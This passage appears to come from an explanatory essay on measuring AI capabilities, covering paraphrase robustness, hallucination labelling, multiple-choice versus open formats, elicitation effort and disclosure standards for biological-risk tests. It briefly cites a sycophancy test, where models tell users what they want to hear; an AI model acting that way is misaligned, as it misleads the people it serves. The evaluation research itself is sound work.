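| Benchmark | Right in the original wording (%) | Right in every wording (%) | Right in at least one wording (%) |
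|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 |

The last column may overstate what a model knows when the model can guess. On a four-option question, a model that guessed at random, independently for each of seven wordings, would be right at least once 87 per cent of the time. A real model's guesses are probably far from independent, since it may favour the same option each time, but some of the "right in at least one wording" results on MMLU could still be luck.

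Average accessibility often did not show which model was better for a given purpose. Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders in 53 per cent of the 118 pairs with nearly equal averages. Most of these reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was on MMLU, where Llama 3 8B scored 10.0 points above Llama 3.1 8B on Reliable@5 but 9.3 points below it on Access@5.

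An evaluator who only resamples one wording of a question may underestimate what a model can do and overestimate how reliably it does it. In a smaller test, Faghih and colleagues compared five samples of the same wording with one sample of each of five wordings. Using different wordings raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

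A change to a model can also strengthen the claim that it can answer a question in some wording while weakening the claim that it can answer the question in any wording. When six Qwen3 models reasoned before answering MMLU questions, the average share of questions they got right in at least one wording rose from 86.3 to 89.5 per cent, but the share they got right in every wording fell from 51.6 to 40.6 per cent.

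These profiles have an important gap for novices, who may not know a concept's name. A paraphrase must keep the original question's meaning, so if the question names regression to the mean, its paraphrases usually will too. The evaluator can fill this gap by building a second profile from wordings of the same story that leave out the name.

Testing questions in two wordings need not take more resources than an ordinary test. On four of the six benchmarks, two wordings of half the questions were enough to estimate every measure about as precisely as one wording of half the questions estimated accuracy. The two exceptions, TruthfulQA and MATH-500, had the fewest questions.

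### How many wordings are enough

A second study from October 2026, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* by Kim, Gal and colleagues, uses different wordings to sort a model's errors. It calls knowledge accessible if any equivalent wording, change of instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer without adding a hint. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, such knowledge is available but not always accessible.

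They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions. When a model got the original question wrong, they looked at its answers to the variants:

- If any answer was right, they called the error a semantic illusion.
- If none was right but the model expressed uncertainty at least once, they recorded uncertainty.
- If every answer was confidently wrong, they called the error a confabulation.

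Kim and colleagues recommend using about ten paraphrases, because the resulting labels agreed well with those from the full set of 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also stress that the share of confabulations is only an upper limit on missing knowledge, since an untried wording might still produce the right answer.

Ten wordings are enough for stable labels across a dataset, but may not be enough for a single question. Gemma answered the median accessible question correctly in only 17 per cent of wordings, and Llama in 13 per cent. If a model has a 13 per cent chance of success on each wording, independently of the others, it will fail all ten about 25 per cent of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5 per cent takes 22 wordings. Because the success rates are so low, the label "accessible" supports the claim that a model can answer a question correctly, but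 gives little reason to expect that it usually will.

Inviting the models to say "I don't know" greatly changed how they failed, but hardly changed how often some wording produced the right answer. Without the invitation, 36 per cent of the errors were confabulations, 2 per cent were expressions of uncertainty and 62 per cent were semantic illusions. When one of the instruction variants included the invitation, confabulations fell to 4 per cent, expressions of uncertainty rose to 32 per cent and semantic illusions rose to 64 per cent.

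The labels were also useful in practice. Seven existing methods for detecting and correcting errors fixed about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4 per cent of the confabulations. The methods had no access to the labels or the other wordings.

### What developers and outside evaluators report

Many published capability tests show the model possible answers, so they are better evidence of recognition than of recall. In the reports examined in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded, closed-ended tests made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

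An evaluator can't estimate a model's score without answer options by subtracting a standard amount from its multiple-choice score, because the difference varies by test and by model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without options. Scores on MMLU were 9.2 percentage points higher with options, but on a test of factual recall about AI the difference was one point and could have been chance. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the format made a difference of 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 points for Claude Opus.

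In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked seven models with web access to choose suitable software for 61 biology tasks, first from a list of 53 options and then without a list. On the 32 questions about what a program does, six of the seven models scored above 80 per cent with the list, and all seven scored slightly lower without it. Guessing would rarely succeed with so many options. The version without a list also accepted suitable programs that weren't among the 53, which may have narrowed the gap between the two scores.

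The other 29 questions described a specific project and left the model to work out what kind of program the project needed. All seven models did worse on these, including those that answered nearly every question in the first set correctly. This looks like the difference between knowing a concept and using it, but Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets separately, so the second may have been harder.

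The number of options a model must select can change the conclusion of an evaluation. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory work, which can be open or multiple choice (SecureBio, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*). *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two multiple-choice versions. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59 per cent when they had to pick one right answer, but o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent when they had to find every right answer. The easier format did not show o3's improvement over o1, although OpenAI's test also used an early version of the question set.

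Developers have begun to replace some of these tests. OpenAI, for example, turned 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures into short open questions, which it describes as harder and more realistic (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026). The same evaluation still includes closed questions and questions with several right options.

How hard the evaluator tried to bring out the ability also matters for a risk ceiling. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes this effort unusually clearly. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the test and suggested ways to get the best performance. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, chose its own methods, reported some scores obtained without OpenAI's Codex software, and tested a variant that had no learned refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 per cent on World-Class Bio, a set of open questions about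 knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

That was about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59 per cent for the older model. But a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 per cent when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. The versions may have differed in ability, refusals or settings. The name "GPT-5.5" alone does not describe precisely enough what SecureBio tested.

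Refusals can distort a comparison however the evaluator counts them. Scoring them as zero treats unwillingness as ignorance, while leaving them out means comparing models on different questions. On one of SecureBio's biology tests, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions but outscored the GPT-5.5 version on those it answered, which may have been unusually easy. Testing a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply, avoids this problem. Anthropic tested such a version of Claude Opus 5 on running harmful influence campaigns and found that it was well short of being able to run them autonomously, a conclusion Anthropic could not have drawn from the released model's refusals.

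Evaluation reports often lacked these details in 2025. Reed and colleagues examined the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. None included an example question, a full account of how the developer elicited the model's ability, or a statement of which specific results would have changed its conclusion.

### What to disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests, covers most of what any capability report needs. One reason for the standard is that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt to bring out its ability. For a name-free test, the report should include:

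- **Model version:** the exact version and test dates, its tools and reasoning setting, and whether filters or learned refusals were active.
- **Wordings:** every name-free and named version, the forbidden words, and how the evaluator checked that only one concept fits.
- **Samples:** the number of answers per wording, the temperature, and the success rate for each wording as well as overall.
- **Cues:** their exact text and position, with the results of matched retries and wrong cues.
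- **Foils:** how the evaluator made them, how often the model accepted them, and its results on the twin stories.
- **Grader:** the grading model or people, the rubric, whether the concept's name earns credit, and agreement with human graders.
- **Style instructions:** any request for brevity, a full explanation, a list or an admission of uncertainty.
- **Refusals:** their number and how they affect the score.
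- **Decision rule:** the results that would have led to the opposite conclusion, and whether the evaluator wrote them down before testing.

Publishing every wording can put the questions into future training data, and in some subjects it can reveal dangerous information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows developers to leave out sensitive details if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Developers can still publish one harmless example to show readers what kind of question the model answered.
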